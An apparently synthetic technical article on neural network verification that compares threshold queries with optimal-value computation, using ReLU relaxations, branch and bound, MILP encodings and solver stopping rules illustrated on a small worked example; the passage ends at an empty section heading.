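# Decision and optimization formulations of neural network verification

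## Networks, input regions and the example used throughout

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network's output has some property for every input in a given set. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, illustrate this with a toy network of five neurons for an unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are the distance to an intruding aircraft and the angle from which the intruder approaches, and its output is a steering angle. For distances between 4 and 6 and approach angles between 1 and 5, we can ask whether the steering angle can exceed 20, or how large it can get. It cannot exceed 20, and its maximum is 16.

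Engineers have asked both kinds of question about more realistic networks. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) studied networks that recommend manoeuvres to a car on a highway, from 84 inputs describing the car's own speed, the vehicles around it and the road. The danger was that a network would recommend moving quickly to the left while another vehicle was there. For one network, they computed the largest lateral velocity it could recommend in that situation, about 1.73 metres per second, and for a larger network they proved that this velocity can never exceed 3 metres per second.

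Verification can be posed as a question with a yes-or-no answer, called the *decision formulation*, or as a question with a numerical answer, called the *optimization formulation*. Both use the same few ingredients.

### Networks, regions and objectives

A feedforward network sends its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and applies a simple function to every entry of the result. In the networks considered here that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

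ReLU(c) = max(c, 0)

ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so each output is a weighted sum plus a constant.

The *input region* X is the bounded set of inputs that a question covers. It is usually a box, with one interval per input, like the distances and angles above. For image classifiers, the usual box contains every image in which each pixel differs from the same pixel of a given photograph by at most some small ε. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, object to this choice for driving because a box wide enough to contain a night-time version of a road image also contains images that no camera could form. They instead used a line segment, which has one dimension even though the image has thousands of pixels. In a simulator, they rendered the same view of the road twice, once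 in clear conditions and once in, say, fog, and blended the two images using a single number between 0 and 1.

The *objective* g is the single number, computed from the network's output, that the question concerns. It can be one output, such as a steering angle, or the difference of two. For a classifier, a natural choice is the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one, which is positive exactly when the wrong label scores higher. Conditions on several outputs also reduce to one number. To check whether the output vector y satisfies a system of linear inequalities Cy ≤ h, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, append layers that compute the largest entry of Cy − h, which is at most zero exactly when all the inequalities hold. The extended network is still a ReLU network because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

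The *threshold query* Q(d) is the question of whether some x in X satisfies g(x) ≥ d. If so, the answer is SAT (for "satisfiable") and comes with a *witness*, a specific input that satisfies the inequality. Otherwise, the answer is UNSAT. The *optimal value* p* is the maximum of g over X. The *output range* is the interval from the minimum of g over X to its maximum, and the *reachable set* is the set of all output vectors that the network produces from inputs in X.

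### The running example

One input, one output and a handful of units are enough to show every method at work. Take

f(x) = x − 2·ReLU(x−1) + 3·ReLU(x−2) − 3·ReLU(x−3)

on the region X = [0, 4], with f itself as the objective. This is an ordinary network with one hidden layer. On X the input x is never negative, so the leading x equals ReLU(x) and counts as a fourth unit.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
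|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x−1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ReLU(x−2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ReLU(x−3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| f(x) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The graph is linear between these points. It has a local maximum of 1 at x = 1 and its global maximum of 2 at x = 3, so p* = 2 and the output range is [0, 2]. A search that starts at x = 0 and moves uphill stops at x = 1, with half the optimal value, and the function's values near that point do not show that a higher peak exists.

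### Active, inactive and unstable ReLUs

A ReLU is *active* at a given input if the number entering it is positive, in which case it outputs that number unchanged. It is *inactive* if the number is negative, in which case it outputs zero. At exactly zero, both descriptions fit. To classify a ReLU over a whole region, we need a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the number entering it. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is active everywhere in the region, and if u ≤ 0, it is inactive everywhere. If l < 0 < u, its state depends on the input, and it is called *unstable*. In the running example, the numbers entering the three ReLUs lie in [−1, 3], [−2, 2] and [−3, 1], so all three are unstable.

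Unstable units are where the difficulty lies. Fix the state of every ReLU, and each one either copies its input or outputs zero. Both are linear operations, and a chain of linear operations is linear (up to an added constant), so g becomes a linear function of x. In the running example, fixing the states gives four pieces:

| Inputs | ReLU(x−1) | ReLU(x−2) | ReLU(x−3) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
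| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | inactive | inactive | inactive | x |
| 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | active | inactive | inactive | 2 − x |
| 2 ≤ x ≤ 3 | active | active | inactive | 2x − 4 |
| 3 ≤ x ≤ 4 | active | active | active | 5 − x |

Three units with two states each allow eight combinations, but only four occur. For example, the last ReLU cannot be active while the first is inactive, because x would have to be both at least 3 and at most 1. With more inputs, the pieces are polyhedra, which are regions with flat faces. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, define the networks they treat by this decomposition.

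In the running example, the bounds l and u can be read off the formula. In a deeper network they have to be computed, and the method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, applied layer by layer. A unit's upper bound is the sum of each positive weight times the upper bound of the value it applies to, each negative weight times the lower bound, and the bias. The lower bound is computed the same way with the two bounds swapped. Interval arithmetic ignores how the units depend on each other, so its bounds can be too wide. In the aircraft network of Wang and colleagues, one hidden unit computes twice the distance plus three times the angle, which lies in [11, 27], and the other computes distance plus angle, which lies in [5, 11]. The output, a steering angle, is the first minus the second, so interval arithmetic puts it in [0, 22]. But the first unit reaches 27 only at distance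 6 and angle 5, and the second reaches 5 only at distance 4 and angle 1, so no input gives 22. The true range is [6, 16]. An upper bound of 22 cannot rule out a steering angle above 20, even though none occurs.

### Linear programs and relaxations

A *linear program* is a set of linear inequalities over real-valued variables together with a linear function to maximize or minimize. Solving one is the easy part of verification. Ehlers (2017) notes in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* that linear programs are solvable in polynomial time, although the simplex algorithm, whose worst case is exponential, is often faster in practice. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the inputs that produce those states satisfy linear inequalities and g is linear on them, so the best value on that piece is the solution of a linear program. On the third piece of the running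 example, the program is to maximize 2x − 4 subject to 2 ≤ x ≤ 3, and its maximum is 2, at x = 3. The whole example takes four such programs. But fifty unstable ReLUs allow 2^50 combinations of states, more than a quadrillion, and that is too many to check one by one even if most of them never occur.

A *relaxation* is an easier problem whose solutions include all those of the original, and usually some extra ones. Its maximum can therefore be too high but never too low, which makes it a *certified bound*: a proven upper bound on g. For ReLUs the standard relaxation is the one Ehlers used. If c is the number entering an unstable unit, with bounds l and u, and a is the unit's output, he replaced the equation a = max(c, 0) with three inequalities:

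a ≥ 0,  a ≥ c,  a ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of the ReLU, the last inequality is bounded by the straight line between the curve's endpoints, (l, 0) and (u, u). The three inequalities enclose a triangle whose two lower sides are the ReLU's graph. For each input, the relaxed unit may output any value within the triangle.

For the middle ReLU of the running example, c = x − 2, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is 2(x − 2 + 2)/4 = x/2. The same formula gives 3x/4 for the first ReLU and x/4 for the last. Write a₁, a₂ and a₃ for the three relaxed outputs. The linear program is to maximize x − 2a₁ + 3a₂ − 3a₃ subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 4 and the three triangles. Since a₁ and a₃ enter with negative weights, the maximum makes them as small as the triangles allow, and the lower sides of a triangle are the true ReLU. These two units cause no error. Only a₂ has a positive weight, and it rises to its upper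 line x/2. What remains is to maximize

x − 2·ReLU(x−1) + 3x/2 − 3·ReLU(x−3)

which equals 0, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 1 at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with straight lines between. The relaxed maximum is 3.5, at x = 3. The network's real value there is 2. The whole discrepancy comes from the middle ReLU, which outputs 1 at x = 3 but 1.5 in the relaxation, and its weight of 3 turns the extra 0.5 into 1.5. Because 3.5 covers all of X, before anyone has split the region into parts, it is the *root bound*.

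Looser relaxations give worse bounds on the same network. According to Bunel and colleagues, Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks, used the inequalities a ≥ 0, a ≥ c and a ≤ u. These let a₂ reach 2 whatever x is, so the relaxed maximum becomes 7, at x = 1, which is the wrong peak. Plain interval arithmetic gives 4 + 3·2 = 10. Tighter relaxations generally take more computation, as *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) also describes.

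### Branch and bound

*Branch and bound* is a search that reduces the error of a relaxation by cutting the problem into parts. For each part the algorithm computes a certified bound. It also evaluates g at concrete inputs, and the best value found so far is the *incumbent*, which can only be at or below p*. A part whose certified bound is lower than the incumbent cannot contain the maximum, so the algorithm discards it. It splits the remaining parts again, and stops when the highest certified bound among them exceeds the incumbent by less than a chosen tolerance. That difference is the *optimality gap*. Bunel and colleagues, who state the algorithm for a minimum, showed that several verifiers that looked unrelated are special cases of it. (How the discarding works when there is a fixed threshold is a matter for a later section.)

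One common way to split is to halve the interval of some input. For the aircraft network, one halving lowers the bound from 22 to 20, which is enough to show that the steering angle never exceeds 20. The other common way is to split an unstable ReLU into an active case and an inactive case, which removes that unit's relaxation error entirely from both parts. According to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), splitting ReLUs is far more efficient than splitting inputs when the input has many dimensions. When the region is one-dimensional, splitting the input is preferable. Ghalan and colleagues cut their blending range into 16 intervals at each camera position and bounded the steering on each interval separately. With only four intervals, one bound was 1.07 times the steering error they could tolerate. A more elaborate bounding method took far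 longer and gave almost no improvement.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is *sound* if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. Liu and colleagues call a verifier *complete* if it is sound and never returns "unknown" or reports a violation that does not exist. For threshold queries, a sound verifier returns UNSAT only when no input in X reaches d, and a complete one, given enough time, answers every Q(d) correctly.

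A verifier that computed only the root bound of 3.5 would be sound but not complete. It would correctly return UNSAT for Q(4), but it would have to return "unknown" for Q(3), where the right answer is also UNSAT. Adding branch and bound on the ReLUs makes the verifier complete, because in the worst case it ends with every ReLU's state fixed and each part an exact linear program. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) uses "complete" for methods that solve a system of constraints and "approximate" for methods that push whole sets of inputs through the network. That division is a little dated, since α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's 2026 competition, pushes bounds through the network on a graphics processor and also runs branch and bound.

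A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer eventually, but not within the time limits used in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect answer loses 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" scores zero. A complete verifier that runs out of time therefore scores the same as an incomplete one that immediately returns "unknown".

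Both definitions assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the question, since one tool could prove that no counterexample exists while another produced one that passed only because of the tolerance, and the judges would have to accept both. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. If its outputs missed theirs by no more than 0.0001, it still earned full points, but the judges could not use it to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues concede that cases very close to the boundary may still depend on numerical details. The running example has such a case at d = 2, a value that f reaches only at x = 3. Changing the last bias from −3 to −2.9999 flips the answer to Q(2) from yes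 to no.

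## What a threshold answer and an optimal value each tell you

The small bias change that flips the answer to Q(2) lowers the maximum of f only from 2 to 1.9998. An optimal value never changes by more than the largest change in the function. But a threshold answer can flip after an arbitrarily small change if the threshold equals the maximum.

Sometimes an engineer needs the optimal value itself. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu et al., 2020) gives the example of a car that steers by camera. An engineer may need to know how far the wheel could mistakenly turn if every pixel can be wrong by up to 5%. A yes or no about one particular angle does not settle this. Loose bounds do not help much either, such as knowing that the most extreme angle is between −40 and 80 degrees.

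### Thresholds and the optimum

Let N(x) be the network's output vector at input x, and let R = {N(x) : x in X} be the reachable set. Assume the region X is bounded and closed (it includes its boundary). As before, Q(d) is the question of whether some x in X has g(x) ≥ d, and p* is the maximum of g over X.

**The answer to the threshold query Q(d) is yes exactly when d ≤ p\***, where p\* is the optimal value. If the answer is yes, some x in X has g(x) ≥ d, and p\* ≥ g(x), so p\* ≥ d. Conversely, if d ≤ p\*, some input x\* attains the maximum, so g(x\*) = p\* ≥ d and x\* is a witness for Q(d).

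This argument needs an input that attains the maximum. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) explain in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* that one exists because the region is closed and bounded and a ReLU network computes a continuous function. If we instead considered f on 0 ≤ x < 3, f would come as close to 2 as we like without reaching it. The answer to Q(2) would then be no, even though no number below 2 is an upper bound on f.

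The answer to Q(d) is yes when d ≤ p* and no when d > p*. Knowing p* therefore answers every threshold query, whereas one query shows only whether p* is at least d. In the running example, a yes to Q(1.5) means p* ≥ 1.5, and a no to Q(3) means p* < 3. The witness returned with a yes may give a slightly tighter bound. If the verifier returns x = 2.8, where f is 1.6, then p* ≥ 1.6. For the lower end of the output range, the same reasoning applies to −g.

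### Strict and non-strict inequalities

At d = p*, the answer depends on whether the inequality is strict. On X, the statement "f is below 2" is false because f(3) = 2, but "f is at most 2" is true. An input with f(x) ≥ 2, the condition in Q(2), refutes the first statement. Only an input with f(x) > 2 would refute the second, and X contains none. In general, g < d holds on all of X exactly when p* < d, and g ≤ d holds on all of X exactly when p* ≤ d. Strong and colleagues ask whether p* can be greater than d, so at d = p* the answer to their query is no, while the answer to Q(d) is yes.

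In one version of their 2018 paper, Bunel and colleagues define the desired property with ≥ but accept as a counterexample any input whose margin is at most zero. An input with a margin of exactly zero would then both satisfy the property and be a counterexample to it. The version published at NeurIPS uses > in the property, which removes the conflict.

Linear programs cannot express strict inequalities such as m(x) < 0, where m is the margin, so *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) replaces this condition with m(x) ≤ −1/12. Proving that no input satisfies the replacement does not rule out margins strictly between −1/12 and 0. In the paper's worked example, m = 1/2 − z₁ − z₂ and both z₁ and z₂ are at most 1/4, so m is at least 0 and no such margins occur.

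*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the competition's query language, which has both strict and non-strict comparisons and requires the user to declare a number type for each input and output. The type affects whether a strict comparison can be replaced by a non-strict one. There are only finitely many 32-bit floating-point numbers, so "greater than d" means the same as "at least the next such number after d". A solver that treats the network as a function on real numbers can't make this replacement, because there is no next real number after d.

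### Reducing several conditions to one number

Specifications usually combine several inequalities. Each specification in the competition lists sets of conditions, and an input is a counterexample if it meets every condition in at least one set. For an image classifier, as Ladner and colleagues explain, each set corresponds to a wrong label, so an image in the region is a counterexample if the network assigns it any wrong label.

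Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, an extended version of the 2018 paper, reduce all such combinations to the sign of one optimum. They minimize a margin. With the sign changed, the construction goes as follows. Suppose the property is c·y > b, where y is the output vector and c·y is a weighted sum of its entries. Add a final linear layer that computes the *violation*

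s = b − c·y

The property fails at an input exactly when s ≥ 0 there, so it fails somewhere on X exactly when the maximum of s over X is at least 0. This is Q(0) with s as the objective.

If a property requires several inequalities, it fails when any one of them fails, so s is the largest of the individual violations, as in the extended network of Liu and colleagues. If it requires only one of several, it fails only when all of them fail, so s is the smallest. A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of its inputs, and the smallest of several numbers is minus the largest of their negatives, so we can express any Boolean formula over linear inequalities on the outputs by nesting linear layers and max-pooling units.

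We can rewrite max-pooling units with ReLUs. Bunel and colleagues break a maximum of four numbers into pairwise maxima and rewrite each max(a, b) as ReLU(a − b) + b. They also write b as ReLU(b − l) + l, where l is a lower bound on b, so that b can pass through a layer in which every unit is a ReLU.

For example, suppose that f must satisfy "f < 1.5 or f > 1.8" everywhere on X. The violations of the two inequalities are f − 1.5 and 1.8 − f, and s is the smaller of them. One extra ReLU computes s as f − 1.5 − ReLU(2f − 3.3). The maximum of s is 0.15, reached when f = 1.65, for instance at x = 2.825. Since this maximum is positive, the property is false and x = 2.825 is a counterexample. Knowing only that the maximum of f is 2 would not be enough to decide the property, because a function that is constantly 2 has the same maximum and satisfies it.

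The reduction lets a single procedure handle properties that earlier work with the Reluplex verifier had to break into separate queries. Bunel and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction does not make a problem easier.

The optimal value contains more information than the decision needs. If the maximum of the violation s is negative, its size is the margin by which the property holds. For example, a toy network with two inputs between −2 and 2 has the output y = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), which equals −|x₁ + x₂|. The property is y > −5, so the violation is s = −5 − y. Its maximum is −1, so the property holds with a margin of 1. Verifying the property only requires proving that s stays below zero, so a certified upper bound of −0.1 would do as well as −1. Interval arithmetic is too loose to prove even this. It puts each ReLU in [0, 4], which allows y to be as low as −8 and s as high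 as 3.

The size of the margin means less when a property combines several inequalities. If we multiply both sides of one inequality by ten, the property and the sign of the optimum stay the same, but that inequality's violation grows tenfold. The margin can therefore depend on how the inequalities are scaled.

### What proves each answer

A yes needs one witness, which anyone can check by running the network on that input. The check is useful because a solver can return a witness that is not a real counterexample. Bunel and colleagues compared several ways of giving 500 collision-detection problems to a solver for mixed-integer programs (linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers). Some variants looked for any solution with a margin of at most zero. They stopped at the first solution with a margin of exactly zero, and some of these solutions were not real counterexamples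 because of the large constants in the encoding. Only the variant that minimized the margin and stopped once it was negative got all 500 problems right.

A "no" answer needs a proof that covers all of X, since failing to find a witness does not show that none exists. Ladner and colleagues write that the correct answer to a competition instance is generally not known in advance, so when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to prove it. It can do so by producing a violating input. A tool therefore loses points for a mistaken "no" only if another tool finds a counterexample.

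Proofs of a "no" answer typically rely on Farkas's lemma. It states that if a system of linear inequalities has no solution, the inequalities can be multiplied by nonnegative numbers and added to give "0 ≤ a negative number". A solver has to find these multipliers, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. One set of multipliers is usually not enough for a network with unstable ReLUs. *PICID* (2025) describes the proof in this case as a tree in which each split separates the two states of a ReLU and each leaf has its own multipliers.

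In the running example, two leaves suffice if we split the middle ReLU. For the outputs a₁ and a₃ of the other two ReLUs, we need only the bounds a₁ ≥ 0, a₁ ≥ x − 1, a₃ ≥ 0 and a₃ ≥ x − 3.

- Middle ReLU inactive, x ≤ 2: it outputs 0, so f = x − 2a₁ − 3a₃ ≤ x ≤ 2.
- Middle ReLU active, x ≥ 2: it outputs x − 2, so f = 4x − 6 − 2a₁ − 3a₃. Adding twice the inequality a₁ ≥ x − 1, twice a₃ ≥ x − 3 and once a₃ ≥ 0 gives 2a₁ + 3a₃ ≥ 4x − 8, and hence f ≤ 2.

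So f never exceeds 2 on X, which means that Q(d) is no for every d above 2.

Real proofs can be much larger. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes the proof trees of Marabou, a verifier built on the Reluplex algorithm. The size of a tree depends heavily on the number of splits, which could be exponential in the number of neurons. Storing a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network.

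*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) defines one kind of certificate for an upper bound and another for infeasibility. A bound certificate can be converted into an infeasibility certificate. If multipliers prove g ≤ B on a leaf and we add the constraint g ≥ d for any d above B, the same multipliers, with a 1 for the new constraint, produce a contradiction. Conversely, if a contradiction uses g ≥ d with a positive multiplier, dividing by that multiplier and rearranging gives a bound on g strictly below d. If the multiplier is zero, the leaf contains no inputs. So a proof of this kind that Q(3) is no always contains a certified bound below 3, although the bound might be only slightly lower, such as 2.99.

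To prove that p* is the optimum, we need both a witness where g equals p* and a proof that g never exceeds p*. For the running example, the witness is x = 3 and the proof is the pair of leaves above. Dutta and colleagues allow a tolerance δ and look for an interval that contains the whole output range and whose upper end u is at most δ above the maximum. Their evidence for u is an input whose output is u − δ and a finding that no input reaches u.

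A proof that the answer to Q(d) is no also covers every threshold above d, but not those below it. A no is therefore hardest to prove for thresholds just above p*. In the running example, the root bound is enough to prove a no for thresholds above 3.5, whereas proving that p* = 2 requires proving a no for every threshold above 2. Witnesses become scarcer as d approaches p* from below. They make up 37.5% of the region for Q(1) and 3.75% for Q(1.9), and Q(2) has only one.

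### Output ranges lose information

An optimal value describes only one objective, so computing the range of each output separately does not show which combinations of outputs are possible. Take a network with one input x in [−1, 1] and two outputs, y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(−x). Each output has the range [0, 1]. From the ranges alone, y₁ + y₂ could be as large as 2. But at most one output is positive for any x, so the sum is |x| and never exceeds 1.

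In their introduction, Dutta and colleagues propose testing whether a perturbed image can receive label j by computing the range of every label's score and checking whether the box formed by these ranges contains a point where the score of j is highest. They state this as an "if and only if", but it holds in only one direction. If the box contains no such point, label j is impossible. If it does, the network may still never reach that point. Suppose that the scores of two labels are x and x − 0.1, for x in [0, 1]. Their ranges are [0, 1] and [−0.1, 0.9], and the box contains the point (0.5, 0.9), where the second label has the higher score. But the network's second score is always 0.1 lower than its first. Maximizing the second score minus the first, the usual objective for a classifier, gives −0.1, which correctly shows that the second label is impossible.

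The reachable set keeps the relations between outputs that the ranges discard. For y₁ and y₂, it is an L-shape made of the segments from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1).

For a ReLU network we can compute R exactly, one layer at a time, as a union of *polytopes*, which are sets described by finitely many linear inequalities. A layer's weights and biases turn each polytope into another polytope. The layer's n ReLUs then divide that polytope into up to 2ⁿ parts, one for each pattern of positive and negative entries. Setting the negative entries to zero in each part gives another polytope. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) works this out for the all-positive pattern, the all-negative one and the 2ⁿ − 2 mixed ones. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2018) shows that a layer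 whose input set is a union of polytopes also has a union of polytopes as its output set, so the procedure can continue through the next layer. In practice many patterns never occur, according to *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026). In the running example four of the eight patterns occur, and the corresponding output polytopes are the intervals [0, 1], [0, 1], [0, 2] and [1, 2].

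Some questions can be answered without the exact set. A linear objective has the same maximum over R as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains R. The hull of the L-shape is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), where y₁ + y₂ is also at most 1. But the triangle contains (0.5, 0.5), so using it to check whether both outputs can be at least 0.4 at the same time would give a yes when the true answer is no.

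### Counting linear programs

Strong and colleagues use the decomposition into polytopes to compare the two formulations. If R consists of k polytopes and the property requires the outputs to satisfy ℓ linear inequalities, verification takes k·ℓ linear programs, one for each inequality on each polytope. Maximizing a linear objective takes only k, one per polytope. They infer that optimizing is likely to be more efficient than verifying in some cases, but leave open which ones.

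The counts are correct, but they compare one objective with ℓ inequalities. To check c·y ≤ d on a polytope, we maximize c·y over it, which is the same linear program that an optimizer solves, and compare the result with d. The counts are therefore equal when there is one inequality, and maximizing ℓ objectives takes k·ℓ programs, the same number as checking ℓ inequalities. Combining the inequalities into a single objective with max-pooling does not help, because it can divide each polytope into as many as ℓ parts, according to which inequality has the largest violation.

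A check can also stop at the first violation. Suppose that f must stay between 0 and 1.5. With four polytopes and two inequalities, a full check takes eight linear programs. If we go through the pieces from left to right and test the upper limit first on each one, the fifth program returns a maximum of 2 and the check stops. Finding the maximum of f piece by piece takes four programs, but the fairer comparison with a two-sided limit is finding the output range, which takes all eight.

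| Task, given k polytopes | Linear programs |
|---|---|
| Maximize one objective | k |
| Check one inequality that holds | k |
| Check one inequality that fails | between 1 and k |
| Maximize ℓ objectives | k·ℓ |
| Check ℓ inequalities that all hold | k·ℓ |
| Check ℓ inequalities, at least one of which fails | between 1 and k·ℓ |

So for a single objective, this method never needs more linear programs to decide a threshold than to find the maximum. Both tasks first need the k polytopes, and Strong and colleagues caution that k may be exponential in the size of the input region's description.

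The linear program with the highest value returns an output vector, not the input that produces it. To get a witness, the method also has to record which part of the input region each polytope came from. According to Strong and colleagues, some implementations do this, typically by keeping a one-to-one correspondence between polytopes in the input and output spaces.

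## Maximizing an output with a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, describes all the polytopes at once, without listing them first. It contains linear inequalities for the whole network and, for each unstable ReLU, one variable that is either 0 or 1. The solver searches over these variables and usually examines only a small fraction of their combinations.

### Encoding a ReLU

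Let c be the number entering an unstable ReLU, with l ≤ c ≤ u and l < 0 < u, and let a be the unit's output. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, replace the equation a = max(c, 0) with four inequalities and a binary variable z:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ c,  a ≤ u·z,  a ≤ c − l(1 − z),  z ∈ {0, 1}

Setting z = 0 gives the inactive state. The first and third inequalities force a = 0, and the second then requires c ≤ 0. The fourth becomes a ≤ c − l, which holds anyway because c is at least l. Setting z = 1 gives the active state. The second and fourth inequalities force a = c, the first requires c ≥ 0, and the third holds anyway.

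For the middle ReLU of the running example, c = x − 2, l = −2 and u = 2, which gives

a₂ ≥ 0,  a₂ ≥ x − 2,  a₂ ≤ 2z₂,  a₂ ≤ x − 2z₂

Now let z₂ take any value between 0 and 1. The output a₂ can be as large as the smaller of 2z₂ and x − 2z₂. The first rises with z₂ and the second falls, so a₂ is largest where they meet, at z₂ = x/4, where both equal x/2. This is the upper line of the triangle from the linear relaxation. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, prove that the largest output lies on the triangle's upper line for any l and u. Before the solver fixes any binary variable, its bound for the running example is therefore the familiar root bound of 3.5.

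The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u, so no convex relaxation can be tighter if all we know about c is l and u. In a network, c is a weighted sum of other units, and Tjeng and colleagues point out that bounds on those units give additional valid inequalities.

### Two programs from one encoding

The same constraints serve both formulations. For the running example, the two programs are:

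| | Feasibility form | Optimization form |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | maximize 0 | maximize x − 2a₁ + 3a₂ − 3a₃ |
| Input | 0 ≤ x ≤ 4 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 4 |
| First ReLU | a₁ ≥ 0, a₁ ≥ x − 1, a₁ ≤ 3z₁, a₁ ≤ x − z₁ | the same |
| Middle ReLU | a₂ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ x − 2, a₂ ≤ 2z₂, a₂ ≤ x − 2z₂ | the same |
| Last ReLU | a₃ ≥ 0, a₃ ≥ x − 3, a₃ ≤ z₃, a₃ ≤ x − 3z₃ | the same |
| Output constraint | x − 2a₁ + 3a₂ − 3a₃ ≥ d | none |
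| Result | a witness for Q(d), or "infeasible" | p* and an input that attains it |

The feasibility form comes from Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*. They set the objective to the constant 0, so all solutions are equally good, and prove that the program has a solution exactly when some allowed input produces an output in the chosen set. They tested it on a network trained to balance a pole on a moving cart, whose two outputs estimate the reward for pushing the cart left and for pushing it right. One query covered states in which the cart was near the centre and moving slowly, and the pole leaned 4 to 5 degrees to the right. It checked whether the estimate for pushing right could fail to exceed the other by at least 100 in any of these states. The solver found that no solution existed, so the estimate for pushing right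 is always at least 100 higher in these states.

Strong and colleagues write the output optimization problem in the second form and report that MIPVerify, a program by Tjeng and colleagues, has solved such problems. But MIPVerify's own robustness test is a feasibility problem. It searches for an allowed perturbation that gives a wrong label a higher score than the right one, and the classifier is robust on that image if no such perturbation exists.

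Computing the range of an output takes two programs, one to maximize the output and one to minimize it. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) makes each program smaller by merging hidden units. If two units with the same output value each feed the next unit with weight 1, the merged unit needs weight 2 to deliver the same sum. When the weights differ, the merged connection gets an interval of weights, again multiplied by the number of merged units. The output range of the smaller network always contains the true range. In the paper's tests on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, keeping more units gave narrower ranges but took longer.

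### Incumbent, bound and stopping rules

In the optimization form of the running example, the solver first solves the relaxation, whose maximum is 3.5 at x = 3, with z₂ = 3/4. Since z₂ must be 0 or 1, the solver splits on it. The relaxed maximum is 1 (at x = 1) when z₂ = 0 and 2 (at x = 3) when z₂ = 1. In the second case, the other two binary variables can also be whole numbers (z₁ = 1 and z₃ = 0), so the solution is feasible for the MILP and the incumbent is 2. The certified bound is the larger of the two subproblem maxima, which equals the incumbent, so the search ends after one split.

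On larger problems the incumbent's value and the best bound approach each other slowly, and the solver stops when they are close enough. Lomuscio and Maganti, Tjeng and colleagues, and Liao and colleagues all used the commercial solver Gurobi, where the MIPGap setting controls this. By default, Gurobi can stop when the optimality gap is at most 0.0001 times the absolute value of the incumbent. Gurobi (2024) shows the log of a minimization that ended with the message "Optimal solution found". The best solution had the value 1,200,012,600 and the best bound was 1,200,006,650, so the reported optimum could have been too high by as much as 5,950.

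A solver maximizing f could stop in the same way with an incumbent of 1.9999 and a bound of 2.00005. These values don't settle Q(2), because the solver can answer yes to Q(d) only if the incumbent is at least d, and no only if the bound is below d. Otherwise it has to continue. The tolerance is also relative, so adding 1,000 to f would let the solver stop with a gap of about 0.1.

For thresholds away from p*, a decision takes less work than an optimum, since the solver can stop as soon as either number crosses d. Gurobi's *Parameter Reference* describes three settings that help:

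- BestObjStop ends the search once the solver has a solution at least as good as a given value. Set to d, it ends the search at the first witness.
- BestBdStop ends the search once the certified bound is at least as good as a given value. In Gurobi's *Using BestBdStop on model*, a member of the company's staff recommends it to a user who wants to prove that a function never falls below 0, since this does not require the minimum itself.
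- Cutoff tells the solver to ignore solutions worse than a given value. If the optimum is worse, the solver returns the status CUTOFF, which answers Q(d) with no. Otherwise it continues to the optimum, which is more than the decision needs.

The first two settings return the same status, USER_OBJ_LIMIT, so the calling program must compare the incumbent and the bound with d to find out which one ended the search. Gurobi advises adding a small tolerance to both values, because rounding can otherwise keep the solver running after it has met the criterion. But if the tolerance puts BestBdStop slightly above d, the solver may stop while its bound is still above d, without proving the property. Setting BestBdStop slightly below d requires some extra search but keeps the proof valid.

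### The threshold as a constraint

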